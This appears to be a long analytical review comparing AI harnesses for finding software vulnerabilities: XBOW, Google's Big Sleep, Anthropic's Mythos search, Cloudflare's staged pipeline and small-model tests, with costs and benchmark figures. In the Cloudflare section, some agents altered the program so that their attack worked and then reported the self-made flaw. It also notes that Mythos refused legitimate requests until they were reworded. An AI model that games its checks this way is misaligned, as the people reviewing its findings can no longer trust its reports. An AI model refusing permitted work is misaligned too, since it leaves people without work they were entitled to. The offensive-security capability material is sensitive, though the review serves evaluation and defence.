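Ziegler presents the result as support for XBOW's product, which gives models a safe and structured way to test live sites. But the experiment removed access to the site altogether instead of replacing XBOW's tools with an ordinary command line. A command line can also send requests to a website, and Codex used one that way on the web puzzles. The result shows that letting an agent interact with its target helps, and a generic harness can provide that too.

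### Different models for different jobs

Mythos was better at finding flaws than at judging them. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria. It also tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

In another test, models judged whether a given script was safe to run against a target. Mythos was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model. XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku, so Opus is the fairer comparison. Mythos often erred by applying the rules literally where Opus had followed their purpose.

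The best model for writing exploits may therefore be a poor choice for checking them, deciding which actions are safe, or logging in. Ziegler (2026), in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, describes 200 cases in which a model has to click the right small button on a page. Opus 4.6 clicked accurately in 54.5% of them and Opus 4.7 in 98.5%, so XBOW did not use Opus 4.6 for logging in. A harness that can assign a model to each job avoids such weaknesses, which a coding agent running a single model cannot do. XBOW has not published a test of how much assigning models by job increases the number of flaws found.

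Ciccone's *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (2026) gives XBOW's wider case for using a platform. She argues that a model tends to stop once it has found one promising result, so something else has to keep track of which parts of a site remain untested. The argument is reasonable, but Ciccone offers no measurements. The solver benchmark could not test it, because the agent is told where to look. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

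### Steps, tokens and dollars

XBOW's limit of 80 steps favours some models over others. Opus 4.7 at first looked worse than Opus 4.6, because it found fewer vulnerabilities in the same number of steps. Ziegler then noticed that Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took small, specific actions. Opus 4.7 got further than Opus 4.6 with the same number of tokens.

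XBOW responded by experimenting with prompts that told the model its steps were limited and that an ambitious instruction was often better. A harness designed around one model's habits can make that model's successor look weak, which complicates any experiment that changes only the model.

The same issue affects the GPT-5 results. GPT-5 does a lot in each step, so the fall from 24 steps to 17 does not mean it did 29% less work. The step limit may also have inflated its 24-point lead on the benchmark. The live demonstration is better evidence here because it limited time instead of steps.

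The ranking of Mythos and GPT-5.5 also depends on the budget. Mythos came out ahead for a given number of output tokens, but Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model. When XBOW adjusted for estimated running cost, Mythos was no longer the best. Ziegler thinks it often makes more sense to let GPT-5.5 run as long as it needs. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* reports that GPT-5.5 won with a fixed token budget, but Ziegler makes that claim only about cost.

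That conclusion may not hold outside web applications. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports results from ExploitBench's creators. Without human hints, Mythos averaged 9.55 of the 16 stages towards full control of a browser engine, and GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 4.30. The full set of runs cost about $36,400 for Mythos and $3,100 for GPT-5.5. A rough tie on websites clearly does not imply a tie on browsers, though it is hard to know how far GPT-5.5 would have got on an equal budget.

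Cheaper models have since made the choice of model harder. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of the benchmark, slightly more than Mythos or GPT-5.5 solved within the same number of steps. On a budget of about $1, it solved around 75%, compared with 65% for the nearest alternatives. With a much larger budget, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Grok 4.5.

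Grok's advantage came mostly from its price, since it used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5. A cost comparison can therefore change when a provider changes its prices, even if the model and harness stay the same. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* gives a similar example in Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which performed just below Opus 4.6 but looked expensive, mainly because the preview version rarely reused stored prompts.

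According to the same post, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, is several months behind the best closed models at testing sites without their source code. Pedhapati and colleagues also found a narrow gap between open and closed models in Hacktron's harness, but their agents read source code.

### Models that came later

Grok 4.7 is the newest model in *AI Evaluation*, XBOW's list of its posts on the subject. The list has no tests of GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so XBOW's published figures provide little evidence of how much its system adds to the strongest models of late 2026.

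In March 2026, Ziegler argued that architecture matters as much as the model. He was responding to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which had concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Ziegler thought this was true of single general-purpose agents but not of XBOW, which divides an attack among thousands of short-lived agents so that one agent's mistakes do not ruin the attempt. His examples include a 48-step attack. He acknowledged that XBOW tests systems within an agreed scope and does not carry out complete intrusions.

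General-purpose models have since become much better at long attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

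The range had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI thinks better scaffolding could improve the results. But two models succeeded in every completed run, so a purpose-built system could show an advantage on this range only by being faster or cheaper, or by getting a weaker model such as GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed.

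## Big Sleep: from a test framework to daily use at Google

In June 2024, Google's security researchers gave existing models new tools and measured the difference, whereas XBOW's published experiments keep the harness and change the model. Google's framework, Project Naptime, later became Big Sleep, an agent that now reviews changes to part of Chrome's code every day.

Naptime came from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Glazunov and Brand (2024) were responding to CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta. Meta had found that language models did poorly at exploiting memory errors, bugs that make a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Glazunov and Brand thought these tests were unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to produce one input that would break the program. It could not write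 out its reasoning, run the program or revise an input that nearly worked.

### A researcher's tools

Naptime replaced the single reply with a loop of up to 16 steps and four tools:

- The code browser shows the source of a function and every place that refers to it.
- The script runner executes Python, for calculations and for building complicated inputs.
- The debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it to inspect its state.
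- The reporter lets the model claim success or give up. A claim of success triggers an automatic check, usually for a crash.

Naptime builds each program with a sanitizer, as in DARPA's contest, so that memory errors crash it reliably.

Glazunov and Brand based this design on five principles. A model should have room to reason at length, a program it can interact with, and specialised tools. Each task should have a check that establishes with certainty whether the model succeeded. The model should also explore different ideas in separate attempts, because models proved very inefficient at exploring several in one run. David and Gervais later got their best results this way.

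### Separating the tools from the extra attempts

Naptime's main result was a perfect score of 1.00 on buffer overflow tests, in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. The previous best was 0.05, so Glazunov and Brand described the improvement as up to 20-fold. But Naptime, running GPT-4 Turbo, needed ten attempts per task to reach 1.00, while the 0.05 came from a single attempt.

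They also published scores for equal numbers of attempts:

| Test and model | One plain reply | 20 plain replies | One Naptime attempt | 20 Naptime attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
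| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

On buffer overflows, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt, so most of the gain did not depend on extra attempts. Without Naptime, no reply fully solved a task, and all the points were partial credit for inputs of the right length.

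One Naptime attempt can use 16 model calls, though, so it is fairer to compare it with 20 plain replies than with one. On buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo still scores higher with Naptime, at 0.71 against 0.20. On the memory-corruption tests, it scores 0.32 either way, and Gemini 1.5 Pro does worse with Naptime than with 20 plain replies. Even this comparison probably favors Naptime, because later steps in a loop have longer prompts and take more compute.

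Extra attempts helped more with the tools than without them. On memory corruption, going from one attempt to 20 raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.23 with Naptime but by only 0.06 with plain replies. The effects of tools and extra attempts therefore can't be completely separated.

The memory-corruption rows come from a corrected version of the tests. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the original tasks had a much easier, unintended solution. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. In their introduction, they report the 0.76 and compare it with a previous best of 0.24.

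Longer attempts may have been a better use of extra steps than more attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 on the original memory-corruption tests with 20 attempts of 16 steps. It scored 0.68 with 40 attempts of the same length, and 0.76 with 20 attempts of 32 steps. If the two higher scores are also for the original tests, doubling the length of attempts raised the score twice as much as doubling their number.

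Weaker models gained less from Naptime on buffer overflows, partly because they struggled to chain the tools together and partly because the prompt left out that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. Adding one sentence with this information raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72, a larger gain than the model got from all of Naptime's tools.

Naptime showed that a bad test can hide a model's ability. Its gains were measured against a baseline with no agent loop, so they don't show that a purpose-built harness outperforms a generic one. Ordinary coding agents now have equivalents of most of Naptime's parts, and the part they are most likely to lack is the built-in success check.

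Glazunov and Brand were cautious about what the scores meant for real work. Each task was a small program known to contain a bug, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding where to look.

### The first bug in SQLite

Google Project Zero dealt with that problem by giving the agent a starting point. By late 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and the team tried it on SQLite, a widely used database engine.

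The method is called variant analysis. Attackers often exploit variants of flaws that developers have already fixed, because fixing one mistake can leave a similar one elsewhere. An agent that starts from a known flaw has a specific theory to test, and the team thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

For SQLite, the team collected recent code changes and removed the trivial ones by hand. It gave Big Sleep the description and text of each change, then asked it to search the current code for related problems. Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

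In the successful run, Big Sleep first looked for a bug in the functions that the change had modified. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that was missing from its copy of SQLite. Big Sleep looked for a built-in feature that would reach the same code and wrote a new test around it. The program crashed because of a different bug, which was in another function and only loosely related to the original change.

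SQLite uses a special negative value in a field that normally holds a column number. The faulty function did not handle that value, so it could write to the wrong place in memory. In Big Sleep's copy of SQLite, an assertion (a check that developers write into their code) caught the bad value and stopped the program. This confirmed the bug but did not show that an attacker could exploit it. Release versions leave assertions out, and the team judged from its own tests that the flaw would probably be exploitable in those versions.

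Until the crash, Big Sleep had only a vague idea of what it was trying to trigger. It then traced the cause and wrote a report that the team considered almost ready to send. SQLite's developers received the report in early October 2024 and fixed the flaw the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI* reports a rival claim from security researcher Alfredo Ortega, who said he had used language models to find a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that April. One success is little evidence of how often the method works, and the team did not say how many code changes it had tried.

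### Why fuzzers had missed it

SQLite's developers and Google had fuzzed SQLite for years without finding this bug, even though a short input triggers it. They missed it mainly because OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, built SQLite without the feature that contains the bug. A second fuzz target included an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. A third set-up could have reached the bug, but few people seem to have used it.

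The Big Sleep team then ran that third set-up for 150 processor-hours with AFL, a common fuzzer, and still did not find the bug. The team made sure that the starting inputs contained the right keywords, and later added those keywords to AFL's dictionary. AFL found the bug quickly only when it started from an input very close to one that triggers the bug. AFL prioritizes inputs that reach new code, but this helped little because an input could reach the faulty lines without supplying the value that makes them fail.

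A search of 150 processor-hours is short, since a 16-core machine can finish it in less than ten hours. The team also acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, because SQLite rejects most randomly altered queries before they reach any interesting code. In 2024, the team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as good as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

### A search that began with attackers' traces

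In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another memory-corruption flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965. This time the search started with clues from Google's threat intelligence staff rather than a code change. The staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not tell which one. Big Sleep used those clues to find it, and SQLite's developers fixed it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

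The case suggests that an agent can turn partial information into a specific bug quickly enough to be useful. But Google did not publish the clues, the number of runs or how much staff helped. If the clues already pointed to one part of SQLite, most of the credit belongs to the analysts. In the university trial, after the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints, it found flaws it had previously missed, so a good starting point can greatly help an ordinary harness too.

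### Chrome's second harness

According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome team has used Big Sleep to find bugs in the browser's graphics code and in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript from web pages. In early 2026 the team built a separate harness around Gemini to search the rest of the browser. This second harness found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could have let a compromised web page process trick the browser into reading a user's files.

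The Chrome team later added support for other companies' models and a knowledge base containing Chrome's past vulnerabilities and full history of code changes. The knowledge base extends the idea behind variant analysis by letting an agent compare new code with every recorded vulnerability. The team also uses models to scan changes before they enter the codebase. A change can make safe code elsewhere vulnerable, and Google says conventional static analysis misses such interactions.

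Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. The average rose from fewer than 47 per release to 536. Android Authority's *Google is rebuilding Chrome security using AI to catch hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) credits Google's AI models with discovering all 1,072. But the figure is a count of fixes, and Chrome also receives bug reports from fuzzers and outside researchers. AI agents now also sort reports, draft fixes and criticise each other's work, so part of the rise may come from faster repairs.

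### Big Sleep against a specialised fuzzer

Two years after the SQLite bug, Google had the data to test the team's guess about target-specific fuzzers. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, Project Zero's fuzzer for JavaScript engines. Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs, so it is much better suited to its target than AFL was to SQLite. V8 is also a hard target because it has mature tests and has been fuzzed for years.

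Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both look for bugs in newly added V8 code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, with instructions to review the new changes and write a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files bug reports.

Groß counted the reports from April, when Big Sleep's daily pipeline began, to September 2026:

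| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep has more raw reports than Fuzzilli, but only 22% of its reports are labeled vulnerabilities, compared with 56% of Fuzzilli's. Early on, Big Sleep found many configuration and integration problems in V8, including one in a mechanism meant to block unsafe settings. These were real bugs with little effect on users' security. A fuzzer that mainly detects crashes would miss many of them, so Big Sleep's higher raw count reflects the wider range of problems it finds.

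The second filter keeps only actionable reports. Groß calls a report actionable if nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one code fix refers to it. 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities passed this filter, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's.

He could not simply count reports marked as fixed. In May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report, assigned it to an engineer and closed it the same day because the crash no longer occurred, although no developer had worked on the report. Most likely, someone had fixed the same bug under another report, and ClusterFuzz had not matched the two because the crashes looked slightly different.

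Groß treats 45 findings against 37 as roughly a tie. If each of the 82 findings were equally likely to come from either tool, a gap at least this wide would arise about 44% of the time. The totals may also favour Fuzzilli because it usually starts first, and when both tools find the same bug, the later report may not count.

A tie is still a big change from 2024, when the Big Sleep team expected a specialised fuzzer to do at least as well as their agent. Models have improved greatly since Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the change can't be credited to the harness alone.

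Groß does not compare the tools' costs. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either tool to find bugs as cheaply as possible. One tool may have cost far more to run than the other while finding a similar number of bugs.

### How many bugs they share

In the bug tracker, 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix bugs before the slower tool can find them. He therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which showed an overlap of about 60%.

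The amount of overlap matters to anyone deciding whether to run both Big Sleep and Fuzzilli. The following figures assume that overlap is the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both tools found, and that each tool's total includes the shared ones. At 25% overlap, the tools found about 66 distinct vulnerabilities: 16 shared, 29 found only by Big Sleep and 21 only by Fuzzilli. At 60%, they found about 51: 31 shared, 14 found only by Big Sleep and 6 only by Fuzzilli. Adding Big Sleep to Fuzzilli would therefore increase the number of vulnerabilities found by 78% at 25% overlap, but by 38% at 60%.

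Even the higher estimate leaves a substantial share of bugs that only one tool found. A specialised fuzzer and an agent with a daily pipeline and crash-based checking each find bugs that the other misses. Groß recommends using both.

Low overlap alone is weaker evidence that agents and fuzzers find different kinds of bugs, because two agents' findings can overlap just as little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a test by the security firm Echo, which ran three models once each in the same harness on three open-source packages. Of 121 potential flaws, 100 were reported by a single model and only one by all three. Many of those were unconfirmed and may have been false positives, which would rarely overlap. Still, a second Big Sleep run on the same V8 changes would provide a useful baseline. If the two runs also shared only 60%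 of their findings, some of the apparent difference from Fuzzilli would be due to chance.

The comparison with Fuzzilli also lacks the baseline needed to measure what Big Sleep's harness contributes. Fuzzilli has no language model, so the comparison does not show how an ordinary coding agent with the same model would have done. Big Sleep's daily task is simple to state, and Google could give it to such an agent with the same copy of V8 and the same budget. ClusterFuzz could check and file both agents' reports, so the generic agent would benefit equally from much of the machinery that makes Big Sleep useful in production.

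### Bugs that do not crash

Crash-based checking also limits what these counts include. Big Sleep could confirm its SQLite bug because a developer had written the broken rule into the code as an assertion. Software also follows many unwritten rules, and a program that breaks one may keep running and return a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these mistakes, called logic bugs, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

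*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) proposes a method for finding these bugs that resembles Big Sleep's early searches. Its agents start from a past bug, work out its cause and reason about where similar mistakes might occur. A fixed search pattern can miss these variants because the surrounding code may look completely different.

Anthropic compared four methods on 21 known logic bugs, using Claude Mythos 5 for each method. An agent reading the source code found 11, while fuzzing with the model's help found none, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the researchers told the model which rule each program broke, code reading found 20 and fuzzing found one.

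The test checked for success by running each input on the old and repaired versions and comparing the results. This worked only because the bugs had already been fixed. An unknown bug has no repaired version, so the certain check that Naptime's designers wanted is not available.

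## Searching real source code with simple and with staged harnesses

Google built Big Sleep specifically to find bugs, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported that an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. This is the strongest case that a capable model needs only a very simple harness.

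### How Anthropic ran the Mythos search

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, used the same procedure for each project:

1. They set up a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, that holds the program and its source code.
2. Claude rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles data from the internet may get a 5.
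3. A separate copy of Claude Code starts on each file, beginning with the highest rated. Its instructions are one paragraph that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability.
4. The agent reads the code, forms a theory and runs the program to test it. It finishes by reporting either no bug or a bug with an input that demonstrates it.
5. Another Mythos agent receives the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which removes bugs that would affect almost nobody.

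Anthropic then sends the most severe findings to professional reviewers before telling the software's maintainers.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They uncovered the 27-year-old flaw, which lets a remote attacker crash a machine, and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several vulnerabilities. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them by the time Anthropic published its account.

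The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues note that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If the "several dozen" findings numbered about 36 and all were real, the search cost roughly $550 per finding.

Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by then, so the total of several thousand rests mostly on Anthropic's own checks. Reviewers had examined 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%, so few of these reports are likely to be false positives. But Anthropic sends reviewers the most severe findings first, and the rest may be less accurate.

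The model mattered. In a separate internal test, Anthropic gave its models one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten targets.

### Whether this is still a bare loop

Claude Code is a generic harness, but Anthropic added simple orchestration and verification around it. Anthropic divided the work by file, prioritized it, ran hundreds of agents and had a fresh agent check the results. It also used a sanitizer for memory errors. In an earlier search of Firefox with Opus 4.6, all 112 bugs that Anthropic reported were real.

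Giving each agent a different file may be the most valuable of these additions. Carlini and colleagues did it partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. The correction for correlated attempts shows how much this could matter. If the correlation is 0.5, as for repeated runs on the XBOW puzzles, 1,000 attempts count as only about two independent ones, compared with about 91 if it is 0.01. The true correlation for OpenBSD is unknown, but a single prompt line assigning each agent a different file could plausibly help more than hundreds of extra runs.

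Anthropic's harness contains almost no security knowledge, though. It has no list of attack types, no special tools for each kind of flaw and no planner. The search is good evidence that Mythos doesn't need those parts, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need division of work and checking, because Anthropic used both.

### Cloudflare's eight stages

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories (collections of source code). Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company first pointed a generic coding agent at a repository and asked it to find vulnerabilities. The agent found some but covered very little of the code.

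Cloudflare estimates that one session, even with subagents, can usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository, or about 100 lines, before the context window fills. The harness then summarises the history and may discard earlier findings. At that rate, covering the whole repository once would take 1,000 sessions with no overlap. The estimate is very rough but compatible with Anthropic's results, since Anthropic never asked one session to cover a whole project.

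The company replaced the single agent with a harness that has eight stages:

| Stage | What happens | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Agents map the code and its entry points, then write the first list of tasks | Agents without a map wander |
| Hunt | About 50 agents at a time each look for one type of attack in one area, and can run test code | A single agent pursues one theory at a time |
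| Validate | A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and cannot add its own | Agents overlook mistakes in their own work |
| Gapfill | Areas that agents examined only briefly go back in the queue | Models drift towards types of flaw they have already found |
| Dedupe | Findings with the same root cause become one record | Many agents report the same flaw |
| Trace | Agents check whether an outsider's input can reach a flaw in shared code | A real flaw may be impossible to attack |
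| Feedback | Reachable flaws create new tasks in the programs that use the shared code | A search of one repository misses effects on others |
| Report | An agent writes up each finding in a fixed format | Free text is hard to sort and track |

Cloudflare considers the trace stage the most important because it separates flaws from vulnerabilities that an attacker could use. Cloudflare also found that a model does better when one agent checks whether code is faulty and another checks whether an attacker can reach it.

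In June, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) advised other companies to start with only recon, hunt and validate, plus a database to save the results. Anthropic's file ratings, separate agents and final check do roughly those three jobs. The two companies' harnesses therefore differ mainly in the number of stages, about three for Anthropic and eight for Cloudflare. The extra five are mostly useful at Cloudflare's scale, since its harness covers 128 repositories, many of which depend on one another.

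#### What the stages contributed

The closest thing to a baseline is Cloudflare's early version, about 450 lines of instructions that had a coding agent carry out a seven-phase audit in one session. A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. Repeating the audit therefore helps, but Cloudflare gives no figure for how many more bugs the eight-stage harness would find with the same model and budget.

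Its figures for filtering are more informative. By June, the harness had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057, or 58%, passed validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. A further check removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository. That left 7,245 for engineers to act on, so a company that counted its findings before this last check would have reported almost twice as many.

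The share of findings that validation rejected fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to better information from the recon stage. If so, better preparation kept the agents from producing many false positives. A more lenient validator would also lower the rejection rate, but Cloudflare has a second system that rechecks the findings with a different model.

Some agents changed the program so that their attack would work, then reported the flaw they had created. A validator that only checked for a crash would accept such a report. Cloudflare now requires a test that runs on the original code.

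Cloudflare gave its hunting agents access to Semgrep, a static analyser, but they did not use it once in a month. They read the code and ran it instead. They did, however, make 25,472 requests through a tool that let them ask people for something they lacked, such as a virtual machine.

#### Other models in the same harness

Cloudflare also ran other frontier models in its harness. These models found a fair number of the same bugs, but they usually stopped after describing a bug well, before proving that an attacker could exploit it. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one working attack.

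This suggests that a good harness narrows the gap between models more in discovery than in exploitation. Anthropic's Firefox tests also show a wide gap in exploitation. Using flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, Opus produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also assesses discovery and exploitation separately.

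However, Cloudflare gives no counts for the other models, and its version of Mythos lacked the extra safeguards in public models. Some proofs could therefore be unfinished because a model refused to write an attack. Even Mythos sometimes refused legitimate requests, then complied when Cloudflare reworded them.

### Small models and a selected function

Days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort founded AISLE, a company that builds such a system. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the function containing the best-known FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had reported, explained where the function's input came from and asked them to assess it. Each model got one request and no tools.

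All eight models found the flaw, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one model produced a complete explanation, and another classified the code as secure.

Recognising a flaw in a selected function is only part of finding it in a project:

**P(found) = P(agent examines the right code) × P(agent recognises the flaw) × P(report survives checking)**

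Fort's test measures the middle term. Fort chose the function, which set the first term to 1, and the test had no checking step. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that people cited the test as if it showed that a cheap model could find the same flaws when simply pointed at a large codebase, a claim Fort had not made.

The models also flag safe code, which is a bigger problem. After a critic raised the issue, Fort gave six of the models the repaired function too, three times each. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* points out that these models flagged the faulty version in all 18 trials, but also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18.

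Across a whole project, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real reports, as in Dolan-Gavitt's medical example. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, because a newly repaired function looks more like a faulty one than most code does. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false reports in a project with 10,000 functions.

Fort accepts that his test gives an upper bound on how well these models would do in an autonomous search. He argues, however, that a well-designed harness narrows the context in the same way before a model makes a judgement, and that false positives are why the rest of the system is needed.

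#### A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel

Fort then tried a full search, described in *System Over Model*, with a scanner that sends every file through three stages. A model writes a short security briefing on the file, a second request uses the briefing to look for bugs, and several rounds of sceptical review try to reject each finding. The reviewers can search the repository for text, but the scanner never runs the code.

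Three models took both the original test and a test of the scanner on the FreeBSD flaw, so their results give a rough idea of what the extra stages do:

| Model | Found the flaw, function only | Found the flaw, whole file in scanner | False positive after repair, function only | False positive after repair, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
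| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With the scanner, false positives fell from four in nine trials to one, and detections fell from nine to six. The drop in false positives comes entirely from one model. The scanner also had a harder job because it received a file of 1,653 lines. Fort counted only false reports about this flaw. Still, this is the pattern to expect from a validator that removes some real findings along with the false ones.

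Fort ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings remained after review. Fort sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real, including one bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The project's security team also began investigating a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. Model use for all of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100.

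This is a good answer to the objection that small models only work on selected code, but it doesn't show that they match Mythos. Fort argues that a scan of any folder containing the FreeBSD flaw would have found it just as well, because the scanner treats each file separately. The scanner would have detected the flaw, but someone would also have had to pick the report out of hundreds, and Fort examined only the top few dozen. He acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE has found with its full system.

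That full system has done better. AISLE reports that it found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished its search. AISLE counted three FreeBSD security advisories from around that time for itself and three for Anthropic. The later findings show that Anthropic's search was incomplete, but Anthropic might also have found these flaws by running Mythos again.

### Public models in an open coding agent

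Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* comes closer to Anthropic's method. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, used the coding agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It chose patched flaws from five of the projects in Anthropic's account and ran each model three times on each:

| Project | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
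| Botan (encryption) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption) | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means the model produced useful leads but missed the actual flaw. Opus therefore found three of the five flaws and GPT-5.4 found two. On wolfSSL, the closest run identified a missing check in the right place but got its purpose wrong. Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's working attack on FreeBSD.

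OpenCode is a generic harness, but Vidoc's workflow had two stages. The model first divided a file into sections in a planning stage, and a separate agent then examined each one. The FreeBSD file had 42 sections. The published prompt included an instruction to focus on the lines containing the flaw. Vidoc explains that the model chose those line ranges itself during planning, rather than being given them as a hint. Agents could also read the rest of the repository.

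However, Vidoc chose the file for its models. Scanning one file cost up to $30, so scanning all 35,000 of FreeBSD's kernel files the same way could cost about $1 million. Ranking files makes such a careful search affordable, but Vidoc did not test whether its models would have ranked the right files highly. Its results also don't include the number of false reports from the other sections, which a person running a real search would have to check.

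#### A small comparison with the model fixed

*Will It Mythos?* (2026) is one of the few tests that ran the same models in more than one harness. The developer behind it, who had built his own bug-finding tool, tested the models on nine flaws that Mythos had found. Each model received the relevant file and could read the rest of the project. He first ran the models in both a basic harness and a full coding agent, such as Claude Code.

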